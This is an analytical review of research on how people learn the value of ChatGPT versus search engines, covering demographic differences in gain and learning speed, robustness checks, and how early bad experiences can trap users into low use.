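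The fast learner reaches equal weight after three uses, but her belief still has a standard deviation of about 5, many times the gap between the two tools. She would need about 150 uses to bring it down to 1. The slow learner would need about 6,500, which would take over a year even if she asked ChatGPT 16 questions a day, the sample's average for search and ChatGPT combined. In the model, even fast learners can hold badly mistaken opinions for months.

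Ma and colleagues re-estimated the model under other conditions to check their results. The uses-to-equal-weight numbers below, calculated from those estimates for the reference user, held up better for one type than for the other.

| Version | Fast learner | Slow learner | Share who are slow learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 3 | 121 | 21% |
| Only data from before GPT-4's release | 4 | 190 | 20% |
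| Starting variance of e^5 instead of e^4 | 1 | 3,300 | 21% |
| Different list of news sites | 4 | 1,400 | 20% |
| Without the most active 1% of users | 2 | 870 | 22% |
| Only searches for information | 5 | 160 | 22% |

In every version of the model, about a fifth of users are slow learners, and fast learners need between one and five uses. Slow learners need between about 120 and 3,300 uses, depending on the version, or between about 50 and 900 with the English score at its average. Six months of records are probably enough to show that some people barely respond to experience, but not to measure how slowly they respond, so the figure of 121 is only a rough guide.

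The estimates for news are also odd. The published variance is 5.777, which fits Ma and colleagues' own simulations only if the number is an exponent, as it is for the other variances. On that reading, a fast learner learns about half as much from one article as from one use of ChatGPT, and a slow learner about as much as from 20 uses. It seems unlikely that anyone learns as much about a chatbot from one article as from 20 conversations. The result may come from assuming that news is equally clear to everyone while experience is not.

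### How choices can reveal beliefs

Ma and colleagues had records of daily visits to ChatGPT, Google, Bing and news stories about ChatGPT for 1,344 people who used ChatGPT at least twice. These users were not asked what they believed.

Suppose two people each start by taking 35 percent of their questions to ChatGPT and eventually settle at 60 percent. Since both start with a belief of 0, the 35 percent implies that c, the value they place on a search engine, is about 0.6. Once they have used ChatGPT so often that their beliefs have stopped moving, the 60 percent implies that its true worth to them is about 0.4 higher than c. If one gets from 35 to 60 percent in a week and the other takes four months with the same number of uses per day, the second has the noisier signals.

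Real records are much less tidy, and they don't show the signals. For each set of values they tried, Ma and colleagues had a computer simulate 100 possible series of signals per user, work out the belief each series would produce, and calculate how likely the user's real choices were given that belief. They averaged the 100 results and searched for the values that made the records most likely. They also tested whether the procedure could recover known values from made-up data.

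A person learns slowly if her experiences are noisy or if she was confident in her opinion to begin with. Ma and colleagues could not estimate both the noise and the initial confidence from people's choices, so they fixed the starting variance at e^4. If older people, say, began with firmer opinions of ChatGPT than younger people, the difference would appear in the model as slower learning. Similarly, c can differ between hidden types but not between groups, so if college graduates are better at searching, this lowers their estimated v instead of raising their c.

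Ma and colleagues' choice of records also matters. They dropped everything from before a person's first contact with ChatGPT, which could be a news story or a visit. If it was a visit, the first day on record includes ChatGPT use by definition, which probably makes early enthusiasm look greater than it was. They also left out 42 people who used ChatGPT exactly once, because learning only shows up in repeated choices, and this would exclude the tenant who quit after one bad answer.

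### Origins in research on brands

Ma and colleagues adapted the model from research on how shoppers choose brands. *Learning Models* (Ching, Erdem and Keane, 2013) traces the approach in marketing to two papers from 1988. In one, people learned about a new product from word of mouth, and in the other, from buying and trying it. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Erdem and Keane, 1996) combined two reasons that choices change over time, dislike of risk and willingness to experiment, which the 1988 papers had treated separately. It fitted the combined model to households' detergent purchases.

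In their model, shoppers learned about a brand's quality from two noisy signals, washing clothes with it and seeing its television advertising. The model fitted the purchases better than a much more flexible formula based on recent buying. In Bayesian learning, only the number of signals and their average matter, not their order.

*Heterogeneous Learning and the Targeting of Marketing Communication for New Products* (Narayanan and Manchanda, 2009) estimated a separate learning rate for each doctor from prescriptions of new drugs and found wide differences. Ma and colleagues add to this work by linking both learning speed and benefit to education, gender, age and ethnicity, so one group can learn faster than another but benefit less, or the reverse.

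Ma and colleagues also simplified the model. Their users care only about how good they expect the next answer to be. Erdem and Keane's shoppers, by contrast, avoid unfamiliar brands because they dislike uncertainty, and in one version they sometimes buy one anyway to find out if it is any good.

### What the model assumes

There is direct evidence against the model's assumption that everyone starts with the same belief. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about images with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy the researchers controlled. After each of ten rounds per task, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then estimated its future accuracy. People who tended to trust automation, and people who knew more about AI, began with higher estimates.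 Groups that differ in familiarity with AI probably also began with different beliefs in 2022.

Opinions also carried over between tasks. Participants who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with one 3 to 4 points higher, even though the AI's accuracy had changed. Ma and colleagues assume ChatGPT has one value to each person across all kinds of questions, so they can't distinguish someone who rightly gave up on it for legal questions from someone who wrongly gave up on it for recipes too.

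**The model assumes that people revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule.** In the same experiment, participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule requires. If everyone does this to the same degree, it inflates every signal variance equally and does not affect the comparison between groups. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzes the data and finds that 67 percent of the reported beliefs did not change at all after feedback. Those that did change moved about 95 percent as far as Bayes' rule requires. This may mean that people ignore most experiences and respond fully to a few, but looking only at the reports that moved favors strong responses, and some participants may have rounded their answers.

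Participants also saw in every round whether the AI was right, even when they had rejected its advice. Outside a laboratory, people who avoid a chatbot don't get this feedback, so the experiment can test how people learn but not how avoiding a chatbot stops them from learning.

**The model assumes that signals are right on average.** A user who doesn't notice that an answer is wrong gets a signal that is too high. If she never notices, her choices after she has finished learning reflect what she thinks ChatGPT is worth, and the model treats that as its true worth. A group that is worse at spotting errors would then appear to gain more per use. To detect this bias, researchers need data on people whose signals don't have it. Ching and colleagues describe a study that allowed advertising to distort shoppers' judgment of products, and could measure the distortion only because some households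 in the data hardly watched television commercials.

The model assumes that nobody uses ChatGPT just to see what it can do, although millions of people did so in its first months. Erdem and Keane found that allowing for deliberate experiments hardly changed their estimates for detergent purchases, but Ching and colleagues point out that shoppers already knew detergents fairly well and had little to discover. They expect more experimenting where people are more uncertain, and the starting variance Ma and colleagues chose implies that ChatGPT users were extremely uncertain. If young men, for example, opened ChatGPT more often out of curiosity, the model's estimate of their utility per use could be too high.

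**Learning explains why people's choices change.** But a person may also keep using Google from habit, or because switching is a nuisance. Ching and colleagues stress that choice data cannot distinguish these explanations without assumptions, because a flexible enough model of lasting differences between people can always reproduce the same pattern. Two of the three, who have spent their careers on learning models, recommend also asking people directly what they believe. Ma and colleagues had no such data.

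The model assumes that ChatGPT's worth to a person never changes. But OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, on March 14, 2023, halfway through the study. Ma and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they used only the data from before that date. ChatGPT can also become worth more to a user as she gets better at asking questions. The model doesn't account for this, so a woman whose use climbs steadily as she improves looks like someone who is slow to learn ChatGPT's worth.

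The order of signals doesn't matter in the model, so an answer from the first week counts as much as one from yesterday. A sensible user of a tool that keeps improving would give less weight to her oldest experiences, though equal weighting may suit a product like detergent.

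## Estimated differences in benefit and learning speed between groups

Ma and colleagues fitted their model to the browsing records of 11,752 American adults from November 30, 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, to May 31, 2023. The records came from a company that pays people to install an app that logs every web address they visit on their main device. Everyone in the sample was active on at least 60 days.

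Only 1,386 of these people, or 12 percent, visited ChatGPT in the six months. The estimates rest on the 1,344 who visited at least twice. This threshold was easy to meet, because leaving the site and coming back, or opening a new chat, counted as another visit. These users averaged 16.5 visits a day to ChatGPT, Google and Bing combined, of which only 1.2 were to ChatGPT. On at least half of the days on record, the user didn't open ChatGPT. One person visited it 2,651 times in a day, probably using a script.

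The estimates are for early 2023, when ChatGPT mostly couldn't search the web and Google and Bing mostly returned lists of links. Search engines now write answers and chatbots search the web, so the two tools no longer differ in the same way.

### Gain per use and learning speed

The table converts the published coefficients into ratios. It shows per-use utility as odds, the chance that people pick ChatGPT divided by the chance they pick a search engine, once they know what ChatGPT is worth to them. The 4.1 for men means a man's odds are about four times those of a woman who matches him on everything else in the model.

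The table gives learning speed as a ratio of signal variances, and a ratio below 1 means faster learning. The ratio of 0.49 for White users means their signals have about half the variance of non-White users' signals, so a White user learns as much from 49 uses as a non-White user does from 100. For English-language searching and occupational exposure, the table uses differences of 15 and 10 percentage points, about one standard deviation among the users.

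| Comparison | Odds of choosing ChatGPT over search | Signal variance |
|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | 4.1 | 0.82 |
| Ages 35–47, compared with under 35 | 0.41 | 1.19 |
| Over 47, compared with under 35 | 0.31 | 1.33 |
| Some college education, compared with none | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| White, compared with non-White | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 15 points more of searches in English | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 10 points more occupational exposure | 1.11 | 0.91 |

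When one group has four times the odds of another, its use is less than four times as high. The model predicts that a non-White woman under 35 who never went to college, belongs to the fast-learning type, and is average in exposure and English-language searching will take 27 percent of her questions to ChatGPT once she knows what it is worth to her. Among otherwise similar people, the figure is 61 percent for a man, 18 percent for a woman with some college education, and 13 percent for a White woman.

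Learning speed differs much less between groups than between the two hidden types, fast and slow learners. Signals are 42 times as noisy for slow learners as for fast ones, but at most twice as noisy for one group as for another. The woman above would need about 75 uses to bring the standard deviation of her belief down to 1. She would need about 58 if she had some college education and about 100 if she were over 47. A slow learner with her characteristics would need about 3,200.

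Ma and colleagues also put the same share of every group, 21 percent, in the slow-learning type, because their model doesn't let a person's chance of being a slow learner depend on education, gender or anything else. If slow learners were more common among people who never went to college, the model could represent this only as somewhat noisier signals for everyone in that group. A gap caused by a few people who learn hardly anything would then look like a mild handicap shared by the whole group.

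### Where the two divides point in opposite directions

Men, people under 35 and people in exposed jobs gain more from each use and learn faster. People without a college education, non-White people and people who search less in English also gain more from each use, but they learn more slowly. Ma and colleagues argue that slow learning can keep these groups from using ChatGPT as much as would benefit them.

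Their visit counts support this for education. Among repeat users, with other characteristics held constant, people with some college education visited ChatGPT 0.19 more times a day than people without, although they gained less from each visit. Slower learning by less educated people could explain this pattern, but so could a difference in how much people look up, because someone who searches more overall can visit ChatGPT more often while taking a smaller share of her questions there.

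The visit counts do not support the argument in the case of ethnicity or language. Non-White users visited ChatGPT 0.6 more times a day than White users, a difference of about half the overall average, and people who searched less in English also visited more. About 15 percent of the non-White people in the panel became repeat users, compared with 10 percent of the White people. If slow learning held these users back, their larger gain per use outweighed it.

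"Non-White" is also a crude category. In Pew's survey, Asian Americans used chatbots much more than Black and Hispanic Americans did, so a result for all non-White users could come mostly from one of these groups and is weak evidence about the others.

### Does a weaker alternative explain it?

Ma and colleagues predicted that better-educated people, White people and people with better English would learn faster and gain more from each use. They expected these people to write clearer requests and judge the answers better, and noted that language models learn mostly from English text. Their estimates agree with the predictions about learning speed but contradict all three about gain.

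Ma and colleagues explain the contradiction by how well search engines already served each group. Using a search engine means choosing the right words, scanning the links and piecing together an answer from several pages. They suggest that this is harder for people without a college education and for people who struggle to put their needs into English keywords.

The same argument should apply to older people, since Hargittai's study linked skill at finding things online to age as well as education. Yet the estimated gain is smallest for people over 47. Ma and colleagues attribute this to weaker AI literacy, meaning less skill at writing requests and interpreting the answers. But they expect people without college education to have weaker AI literacy too. Both groups should therefore gain more because they are worse at searching online, and gain less because they are worse at using the chatbot.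 The theory doesn't determine which effect is stronger in either group, so it is compatible with estimates of either sign, and the signs are a weak test of it.

The browsing records don't show how well each group does with a search engine alone, which a better test would measure. Without that, even the fourfold odds for men could mean either that ChatGPT worked well for men in 2023 or that Google worked worse for them than for women.

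People without a college education might also seem to gain more because they were less likely to notice when ChatGPT was wrong. Early versions made up facts often enough for this to matter.

ChatGPT and Google also do different things. Someone who asks ChatGPT to write a cover letter isn't really choosing it over Google, but the model counts every visit as a choice between the two. Ma and colleagues partly addressed this by dropping searches that ChatGPT couldn't replace, namely those meant only to reach a particular site or to buy something. They did not remove visits to ChatGPT that had nothing to do with searching. After this check, the odds ratio for people with some college education, relative to people without, rose from 0.58 to 0.66, so most of the difference remained.

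### Who is missing from the estimates

The estimates exclude the nearly nine in ten panel members who never used ChatGPT. How much this matters depends on why they didn't use it. People who expect to gain from a tool are more likely to try it, so when few members of a group try it, those who do are probably keener than the rest.

About 9 percent of panel members with no college education became repeat users, compared with 15 percent of those with some. The less educated users were therefore a more select group, which may partly explain their larger gain per use. An average person with no college education might have gained less than estimated.

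Selection can't explain the results for gender and ethnicity in the same way. Only 7 percent of women became repeat users, compared with 18 percent of men, so the women who did should have been the keener group, yet their estimated gain is much smaller. White users were also a more select group than non-White users, and their estimated gain is smaller too. If selection affected these comparisons, the true differences by gender and ethnicity were probably larger than the estimates. This assumes that people stayed away because they expected little benefit, but many may not have heard of ChatGPT.

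### Different starting beliefs

The model assumes that everyone starts with a belief of 0 about ChatGPT. If women expected less of it than men did and started at −1, they would take 16 percent of their first questions to ChatGPT instead of 35 percent. Their low early use would then show up in the estimates as something else, such as ChatGPT being worth less to women. This could explain part of the fourfold difference in odds.

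Women may have expected less, since American women are more pessimistic about AI than men. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* paired people from its 2023 survey with people of the same age, gender, education and occupation from its 2024 survey. Generative AI use rose more in pairs where the person from 2024 was more optimistic about AI's effect on society. This link held for both sexes and was slightly stronger for women. A better understanding of AI also went with more use for both sexes. However, the pairs consist of different people, and optimism may result from use as well as cause it.

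The estimates for education have the same problem. Daepp and Counts found that people in counties with many graduates searched for ChatGPT more during the same six months, so graduates probably knew more about it before they tried it. People who start with a roughly correct opinion reach the right one quickly, which looks like fast learning in the model.

### A rough measure of English

Ma and colleagues measure English literacy by the share of a person's searches that are in English, but this share reflects habit. A fluent English speaker may search for recipes in Korean, and someone who reads English with difficulty may still search for a shop by its English name.

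For half of the panel, at least 15 percent of searches were classified as non-English, which seems oddly high for the United States. The language-detection software probably misclassified some brand names, surnames and other short queries. If so, the measure depends partly on what people search for, and a person who looks up many products would appear to know less English than one who types whole questions.

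Ma and colleagues found that the panel's average of 78 percent matched the figure for the US population. But the Census Bureau has no data on the language people search in, so the population figure probably describes the language they speak at home. If so, the match doesn't show that the measure works.

### How well the estimates hold up

Ma and colleagues report extremely precise estimates, such as a coefficient for men of 1.403 with a standard error of 0.017. But the published formula treats 134,022 days of browsing as independent observations, although they come from 1,344 people whose habits are similar from day to day. The comparison of visits per day, which uses each person once, is much less certain. The difference between men and women is 1.7 times its standard error, and researchers usually want about 2 before they rule out chance. Visits are not the same as benefit, but the contrast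 suggests that the model's standard errors are much too small.

Estimates from different methods give a better idea of the uncertainty. Ma and colleagues re-estimated the model in six other ways, and the differences in gain per use kept the same direction each time. The odds for men were 2.4 to 5.4 times those for women. The odds for people with some college education were 0.58 to 0.84 times those for people without, and the odds for White users were 0.19 to 0.55 times those for non-White users.

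Learning speed was less stable. The table shows the ratio of signal variances in each version.

| Version | Some college | Men | White | 15 points more searches in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Only data from before GPT-4's release | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Age in years instead of three groups | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.06 |
| Starting variance of e^5 instead of e^4 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
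| Different list of news sites | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Without the most active 1% of users | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Only searches for information | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.83 |

When Ma and colleagues entered age in years instead of in three groups, the estimated effect of English on learning changed sign, from −0.757 to +0.381, so in this version people who searched more in English learned more slowly. The effect of college education fell to nearly zero (−0.024, with a standard error of 0.038). The published table marks that coefficient as significant at the 1 percent level, which can't be right because the standard error is larger than the estimate. Ma and colleagues describe this version as consistent with their main results. That is true for ethnicity, gender and occupational exposure, but this version doesn't support the claim that people with college education learn faster.

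In the same version, age has a smaller effect on benefit. In the main estimates, the odds for people over 47 are 0.31 times those for people under 35. With age in years, the odds for a 60-year-old are about 0.7 times those for a 25-year-old, though the exact figure could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8 because the published coefficients are rounded. Older people still gain less, but the size of the difference depends heavily on whether age is entered in groups or in years.

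The learning gap between White and non-White users depends on very few people. Leaving out the most active 1 percent, about 13 users, raises the ratio of non-White to White learning speed from 0.49 to 0.90, so White users learn about 10 percent faster instead of twice as fast. Men's advantage in learning speed also nearly disappears.

Ma and colleagues write that the panel doesn't differ significantly from the US population, but 44 percent of its members had some college education, compared with 62 percent of the population, and 38 percent were men, compared with 48 percent. In a sample of almost 12,000 people, neither gap can be due to chance. The comparisons between groups could still be right if the panel's graduates resemble other graduates, but people who sell their browsing history may differ from those who don't.

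The paper's text also contradicts its tables in two places. One sentence says that people with lower occupational exposure learn faster, but the coefficient it cites, −0.925, means the opposite. An appendix says that White users and those with greater English literacy visited ChatGPT more often, but both coefficients in the table below it are negative. Both sentences are probably mistakes, because the abstract matches the coefficient on exposure and the main text matches the table on English literacy.

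An October 2024 version of the abstract reported the same pattern for education, ethnicity, gender and age, but it referred to a background in IT where the later version refers to occupational exposure. The agreement between the two versions adds little evidence for the pattern, because both describe the same product in the same months. The paper won a prize at a 2025 conference, but as of mid-2026 neither the lead author's website nor IDEAS, a bibliography of economics research, listed a journal publication for it.

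### Do people get better results with experience?

No later study seems to have estimated learning speed by education, gender, age or ethnicity. Several studies from 2026 examine whether people get better results from a chatbot the longer they have used it. The model rules this out because it treats ChatGPT's value to each person as fixed.

Anthropic (2026) compared users of its chatbot Claude in one week of February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow task, such as valuing a company, and 4 points after also accounting for the version of Claude, the country and whether the conversation was for work. Longer-term users also went back and forth with Claude more and were less likely to hand over a task with a single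 instruction.

Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and it may favor the way experienced users write. The comparison also leaves out everyone who signed up and quit. If half of all new users succeed 70 percent of the time and the other half 50 percent, the average is 60 percent. If half of the less successful group then leaves, the average among those who stay is about 63 percent, although nobody has improved. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, and also that its earliest customers may have been more technical. Learning in Ma and colleagues' sense would produce the same pattern, because the people who leave are mostly those who have concluded that the tool does little for them.

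To separate users' improvement from the effect of some users leaving, researchers have to follow the same people over time. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so that most would be new users, and sampled people by the number of days they used it, from one to 50 or more.

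The heaviest users completed more of their tasks, wrote more complex messages and used Copilot for more professional work, but they did so from their earliest conversations. Individual users changed very little over the six months. Their rate of completed tasks rose by 0 to 2 percent and the complexity of their messages by 6 to 10 percent, while the differences between heavy and light users were about ten times as large. Copilot's users as a whole shifted toward more complex tasks, mainly because people who joined later differed from those who joined earlier.

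On this evidence, much of Anthropic's gap probably comes from which users stay. But Hicke and Tomlinson's measure of success is weak. They had a language model judge whether each task was complete, and two people who judged a sample of the same conversations agreed with each other on only 62 percent. In a public set of chats, the conversations the model marked as incomplete were often ones in which the user had no real task and had typed something like "Hi." The measure mostly reflects whether people asked for something definite, so it could miss real improvement in the answers they got. Users may also have had less to learn in six months with Copilot in 2024 than in a year with a 2026 chatbot that can carry out long pieces of work.

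In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied how people word their requests, separately from the subject, in about 140,000 conversations by 7,955 users of a free chatbot site between April 2023 and May 2024. People settled into their own ways of asking within the first few conversations and kept reusing phrases from that period. Users who varied their wording more at the start kept using the site longer. This may be because trying things out helped them, or because curious people both experiment more and stay longer. When users switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to vary their wording again.

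These findings are hard to reconcile with a model in which the first use counts no more than the fiftieth. But a user's opinion of the answers can change even if she words her requests the same way every time. The users were also unusual, because they came to a site where developers share AI models and agreed to publish their chats in return for free access. Hicke and Tomlinson found that a larger collection of chats from the same source contains far too many heavy users to represent the public.

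None of these studies compares learning between demographic groups. Anthropic sorts people by when they signed up, Hicke and Tomlinson by how many days they were active, and Zhu and colleagues by how long they kept coming back. The studies do suggest that individuals differ widely from early on, as the hidden types in Ma and colleagues' model imply, and that months of practice don't reliably remove these differences.

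Even when researchers ask people what they believe about AI, it is still hard to tell whether those beliefs shape how people use it or result from using it. In a later report, Anthropic (2026) matched a survey of about 9,700 Claude users with records of how they used it. People who handed over whole tasks more often also thought AI could do a larger share of their work. Anthropic points out that delegating may teach people what AI can do, or that people who already think highly of AI may delegate more.

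Women made up 12 percent of that survey's respondents. Compared with men in similar occupations, they handed over whole tasks 7 percentage points less often and used Claude's coding tool less. They spent more active time in chat and worked through tasks with Claude in more steps. Anthropic's earlier report found that longer-standing users, who succeeded more often, also worked this way. These records don't support Ma and colleagues' suggestion that men gain more per use because they are more skilled with AI. But because so few women took part, those who did may be more committed to Claude than women who use chatbots generally.

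## How early bad experiences can stop people using a chatbot

Ma and colleagues' belief trap affects only people who underrate ChatGPT, because those who overrate it keep using it and soon learn that it is worse than they thought. The harm depends on how far bad luck can lower someone's opinion of ChatGPT and how long that opinion takes to recover.

### One bad answer

If the model's reference user, the young woman who never searched in English, is a fast learner, she starts by taking 35 percent of her questions to ChatGPT. Each answer gives her a noisy signal of ChatGPT's value to her, with a standard deviation of about 12.5. About one in six first answers would be at least one standard deviation worse than average. If hers is exactly one standard deviation worse, her estimate of ChatGPT's value falls from 0 to −3.1, and she then takes 2 percent of her questions to it.

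The same bad luck affects a slow learner much less. Her signals have a standard deviation of about 81, so she gives little weight to any one of them, and her share falls only from 26 to 16 percent. Only a run of poor answers discourages her, but she then needs a long run of better ones to return.

### How long a low opinion lasts

The typical effect of luck on a person's belief after n uses is

√(n × V) ÷ (n + K)

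where V is the signal variance and K is the number of uses at which experience weighs as much as the starting belief. The effect is zero before the first use and fades after many uses, when good and bad luck cancel out. It peaks after K uses, and the peak is always half the standard deviation of the starting belief, or 3.7. Fast and slow learners therefore face errors of the same size, but a fast learner reaches the peak after 3 uses and a slow learner after 121.

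Suppose each woman has reached her peak and, through bad luck, holds a belief of −3.7. If nobody cut back along the way, about one in seven fast learners and one in ten slow learners would be at least that pessimistic. The table assumes 16 questions a day.

| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions she takes to ChatGPT | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Time between uses | 5 days | 7 days |
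| Time to repeat her 3 or 121 uses at that pace | 2 weeks | 2.4 years |
| Time to halve her error if use picks up as her belief recovers | 12 days | 14 months |

The third row is the simpler calculation, but it overstates the delay because it holds her pace fixed. The last row lets her pace rise but assumes that every later answer is exactly average. At the sample's average English score, the times in the third row fall by almost half. But a few very heavy users pull up the average of 16 questions a day. On the median day in the records, people asked only three, and at that rate every delay is about five times as long.

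If the women had been lucky instead and believed +3.7, they would take about 95 percent of their questions to ChatGPT. The fast learner would use it another 3 times within a day, and the slow learner another 121 times in about eight days.

### Older versions of the idea

This lopsidedness is known as the hot stove effect. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that anyone who repeats what has worked and drops what hasn't becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are. The bias is strongest against risky and new options, and ChatGPT was both risky and new in 2022. They also showed that learning from experience can make people avoid such options even if they don't dislike risk or change, which is how people usually explain the avoidance.

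This can happen even if people don't give up an option completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the result to learners who still choose an option, but less often, when they think it is worse, as Ma and colleagues' users do.

Denrell and March also found that slower learning protects against the error, though slower learners stick longer with options that really are bad. Ma and colleagues found instead that slow learners are more likely to get stuck. The results differ because Denrell and March's slow learners react less to the same evidence, while Ma and colleagues' slow learners react less because their evidence is noisier. Their caution only makes up for the extra noise. Their errors peak at the same size as fast learners' errors, and they need about 40 times as many uses to get past the peak.

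Planning ahead reduces the risk of giving up too early but doesn't remove it. The economist Michael Rothschild showed this in 1974 with the example of a shopkeeper who doesn't know which of a few prices earns most. Trying a price that looks bad loses sales, so even a shopkeeper who experiments in the best possible way may stop too early and charge the wrong price forever. The trap Ma and colleagues describe is weaker, because people always have some chance of opening ChatGPT again and so everyone would eventually learn how useful it is. Someone who tries a free chatbot again also loses much less than a shopkeeper does in a day of poor sales.

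Ma and colleagues compare the belief trap to a poverty trap, in which people stay poor because they lack the money to invest in anything that would make them richer. Both traps reinforce themselves, and Ma and colleagues think people rarely escape either without outside help. But unlike most poor families, people in a belief trap don't think they are missing anything.

### The simulations

Ma and colleagues simulated two people to see how often early bad experiences would stop them using a chatbot. One is a non-White woman aged 35 to 47 with no college education, no searches in English and no occupational exposure. The other is a White man under 35 with some college education and the highest English score and occupational exposure. Both belong to the slow-learning type. Based on the published estimates, her experience weighs as much as her starting belief after about 145 uses, and his does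 after about 8.

Each simulated person chose between ChatGPT and a search engine 16 times a day. Ma and colleagues ran 10,000 random histories per person and counted a person as trapped if, after a year, their chance of choosing ChatGPT was below 1 percent of what it would be if they knew its true value. With that knowledge, the woman would take about 55 percent of her questions to ChatGPT, or nine a day, so she counts as trapped only if she uses it less than once every 11 days. If she used it once a week, she would lose almost as much but wouldn't count as trapped.

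Ma and colleagues report the trap rates only in a chart, but they describe the woman as "substantially more likely" to be trapped than the man. Part of the gap could arise because he gains more from ChatGPT, and people who gain more use it more and so learn more. But when Ma and colleagues made ChatGPT's true value the same for her as for him, she was still trapped more often, so slower learning alone is enough to produce a gap in the model.

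Ma and colleagues then tried three remedies. The most practical was training, in which the simulated woman uses ChatGPT a set number of times before she starts choosing for herself. After 200 to 400 uses, her trap rate was close to the man's. They describe this as less than 25 days of looking things up, but that assumes she takes every question to ChatGPT.

This training works mostly because she can't stop using the chatbot during an early run of bad answers. It doesn't give her an accurate opinion. By the formula above, the typical effect of luck on her belief after 300 uses is still about 3.5, close to its peak, and about 7 percent of women like her would finish the course with a belief low enough to count as trapped.

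In the simulation, reading news about ChatGPT took two to four years to bring her trap rate close to his, but at the sample's average rate of about one article every 100 days, that is only roughly 7 to 15 articles. By the model's doubtful estimate, one article is worth 24 uses to this woman, so 7 to 15 articles are worth about 180 to 360 uses, which matches the training result. If that estimate were right, she could get the benefit of the whole course from an afternoon's reading, so the simulation is weak evidence that reading is a poor remedy.

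A better chatbot would have to raise its true worth to her by about 300 to 1,000 percent, or let her learn 10 to 50 times faster. The scale's zero is the starting belief, so these percentages don't mean that the chatbot has to be 4 to 11 times as good. A 300 percent rise would take her from 55 to 98 percent of questions with full knowledge. That is a large change, but chatbots have improved a great deal since early 2023. To benefit, a trapped person would still have to open the new version or hear about it from someone else.

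### Doubts about the simulations

The two simulated people are about as far apart as the model allows. The woman's English score of 0 is more than five standard deviations below the average among users, and the man's occupational exposure is almost seven standard deviations above average. If she had average English and exposure, she would need about 71 uses instead of 145, and some college education would reduce that to 54. The drop from 71 to 54 is a fairer measure of the effect of education than the gap between 145 and 8. About four in five users belong to the fast-learning type, whose low opinions pass much sooner.

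The size of the errors also depends on the starting variance, which Ma and colleagues assumed. The only alternative they tried was a larger variance, which raises the peak error from 3.7 to 6.1. A much smaller variance may be more realistic. Across the users in the sample, ChatGPT's true worth has a standard deviation of only about 1.2, calculated from the estimates as if users' characteristics were unrelated. If people had started with that much uncertainty, the peak error would be about 0.6. An error that size would cut the fast learner's share of questions from 35 to about 23 percent, a drop far too small to trap them.

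The assumption also makes the users' behavior odd. A woman with a belief of −3.7 at the peak is still uncertain enough to think there is almost a one in five chance that ChatGPT suits her better than a search engine. Most people would try a free tool again given that chance, because a better tool would be useful to them for years. Ma and colleagues' users don't, because they consider only the next question, whereas Rothschild's shopkeeper would keep experimenting for longer.

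Simulated people also have no friends or colleagues to show them what they are missing. When they avoid ChatGPT, they avoid AI altogether, whereas real people who use a search engine now often see an AI-written answer above the links.

### People who try AI and stop

Few studies follow people who gave up. Ma and colleagues' visit counts don't show how many people left after one disappointing session, because a single sitting could count as several visits. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), which uses browsing records from American households, counts a household as having adopted ChatGPT only from the start of three consecutive weeks of use. That is sensible for studying lasting users, but it leaves out households that tried ChatGPT and stopped sooner.

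In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft software engineers as they got access to Copilot CLI, a coding assistant that works through typed commands. They counted engineers who used it on at least 5 of the first 14 days as having stayed. Engineers who already used an older version of Copilot in their code editor had 49 to 83 percent higher odds of trying the new tool, but 12 to 15 percent lower odds of staying. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that these engineers had a familiar tool to fall back on. If so, many of them stopped for a good reason, rather than because a bad early experience put them off.

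Engineers who wrote more code were also more likely to stay, while years at the company and career stage made little difference. The study didn't cover gender, age or ethnicity.

Colleagues mattered most for trying the tool. Where more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager already used it, an engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high as where nobody did, and the odds of continuing to use it were 66 percent higher. This could be because engineers learn from each other, but Murphy-Hill and colleagues can't rule out that similar people work together, and some managers may have told their teams to use it. If people do learn from each other, early bad experiences should be least likely to stop people using AI in offices where it is common, and most likely to stop those who know nobody who uses it.

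O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 868 scientists who write code, most of them at American universities, for *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*. Of these, 210 who had never tried AI for coding, or had tried it and given up, wrote down their reasons. The most common were wanting to build their own skills (21 percent), ethical objections (21 percent) and having no need for it (20 percent). Almost as many said that it didn't save time (20 percent) or wasn't accurate (19 percent). One had lost hours because ChatGPT made up a software function.

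Only the last two reasons could easily come from a belief trap. Because some scientists gave both, at most about 39 percent of the 210 gave at least one of them, and some of that group had never tried the tools or had judged them fairly. Pew Research Center (2026) found a similar pattern nationally, with non-users citing lack of interest more often than doubts about accuracy.

Women in the scientists' survey used AI for coding less often than men, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The two lowest points on that scale are for people who had given up and people who had never tried, so the average can't show whether more women than men had quit. The respondents were also volunteers, not a random sample.

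First impressions predict who returns. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analyzes logs from Asta, an AI tool for researchers, and reports that first-time visitors who gave an answer a thumbs-up were likely to come back, while those who did nothing on the page were the least likely. Visitors who took an action that suggested frustration were also less likely to return. The belief trap would produce this pattern, but so would a tool that works well for some fields and poorly for others.

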